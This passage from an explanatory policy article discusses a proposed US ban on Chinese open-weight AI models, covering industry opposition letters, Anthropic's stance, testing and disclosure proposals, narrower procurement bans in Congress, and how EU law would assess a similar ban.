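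The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that companies adopting a model take on its developers' priorities and assumptions. Its comparison with Huawei supports acting early, when a ban would have fewer copies to cover. CEPA's *AI Confusion* also claims that Chinese developers built their models on stolen American technology. But even the House committees do not recommend a general ban.

Industry answered in two letters, which some accounts treat as one. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept full access. They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies sent their own letter, according to an article by the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras for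 the Atlantic Council. OpenAI and Google later signed too.

Most of the large signatories had something to gain. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their services. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Schnapper-Casteras, who also opposes a ban, is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in technology. He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He wants the government to punish fraud and theft instead of prohibiting code.

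Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has the opposite commercial interest, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. *Regulate, Don't Ban* supports the tests but argues that the distillation policy would in practice let the government ban Chinese models on unproven allegations.

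A testing rule that treated all models alike would be easier to defend in court than a ban based on nationality, because the government could point to a measured danger and to a way for developers to comply. The testing would have to happen before publication to do much good, because if a model failed after its release, the government would still have to pursue copies.

### Where policy stood in December 2026

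By early December 2026, the United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. The White House reportedly preferred banning specific models to a blanket ban, but it had not announced any bans for private users. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek applied only to federal civilian agencies.

The administration's testing framework of 4 August asked developers to submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities and left out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Those open-weight models might still face review later if their capabilities jumped. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that open models pose foreseeable risks and shouldn't be exempt from review.

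In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office had considered it, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The requirement would discourage use of the models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the idea had.

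A disclosure duty raises its own free-speech question because it forces companies to speak. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free", but upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. A requirement to state that a chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen looks more like the meat label, and would be easier to defend than a requirement to warn that the chatbot endangers national security.

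Relations with China also made a ban less likely in the short term. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and spoke warmly of China. Hours after his return, the two House chairmen urged him to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power and have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

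Congress was considering narrower bans. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese developers, Zhou reported in October. The ban would also cover derivatives made by further training, compression, merging or distillation, which would probably include DeepSeek's small models based on Qwen and Llama. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop all federal agencies from buying software built on restricted models. Both measures would restrict the government's own purchases and use, where the speech objection is weakest.

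### A similar ban under EU law

EU courts would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and pass on information across borders, but allows limits that have a basis in law, serve a recognised public interest and are proportionate. A court would therefore ask whether a milder measure, such as a ban on use in hospitals and power grids, would achieve the same aim.

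In March 2022 the EU prohibited broadcasters and internet providers from carrying the Russian state outlet RT, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July. The judges gave weight to the war in Ukraine and to the fact that the ban was temporary. It would be harder to justify a permanent peacetime ban on a general-purpose model because of what some users might do with it.

A ban by a single member state could also conflict with EU law, because the AI Act sets common rules for general-purpose models and leaves decisions on withdrawing them to the Commission. The ban would be most likely to stand if the state could show a threat to national security, since the EU treaties leave responsibility for national security to each member.
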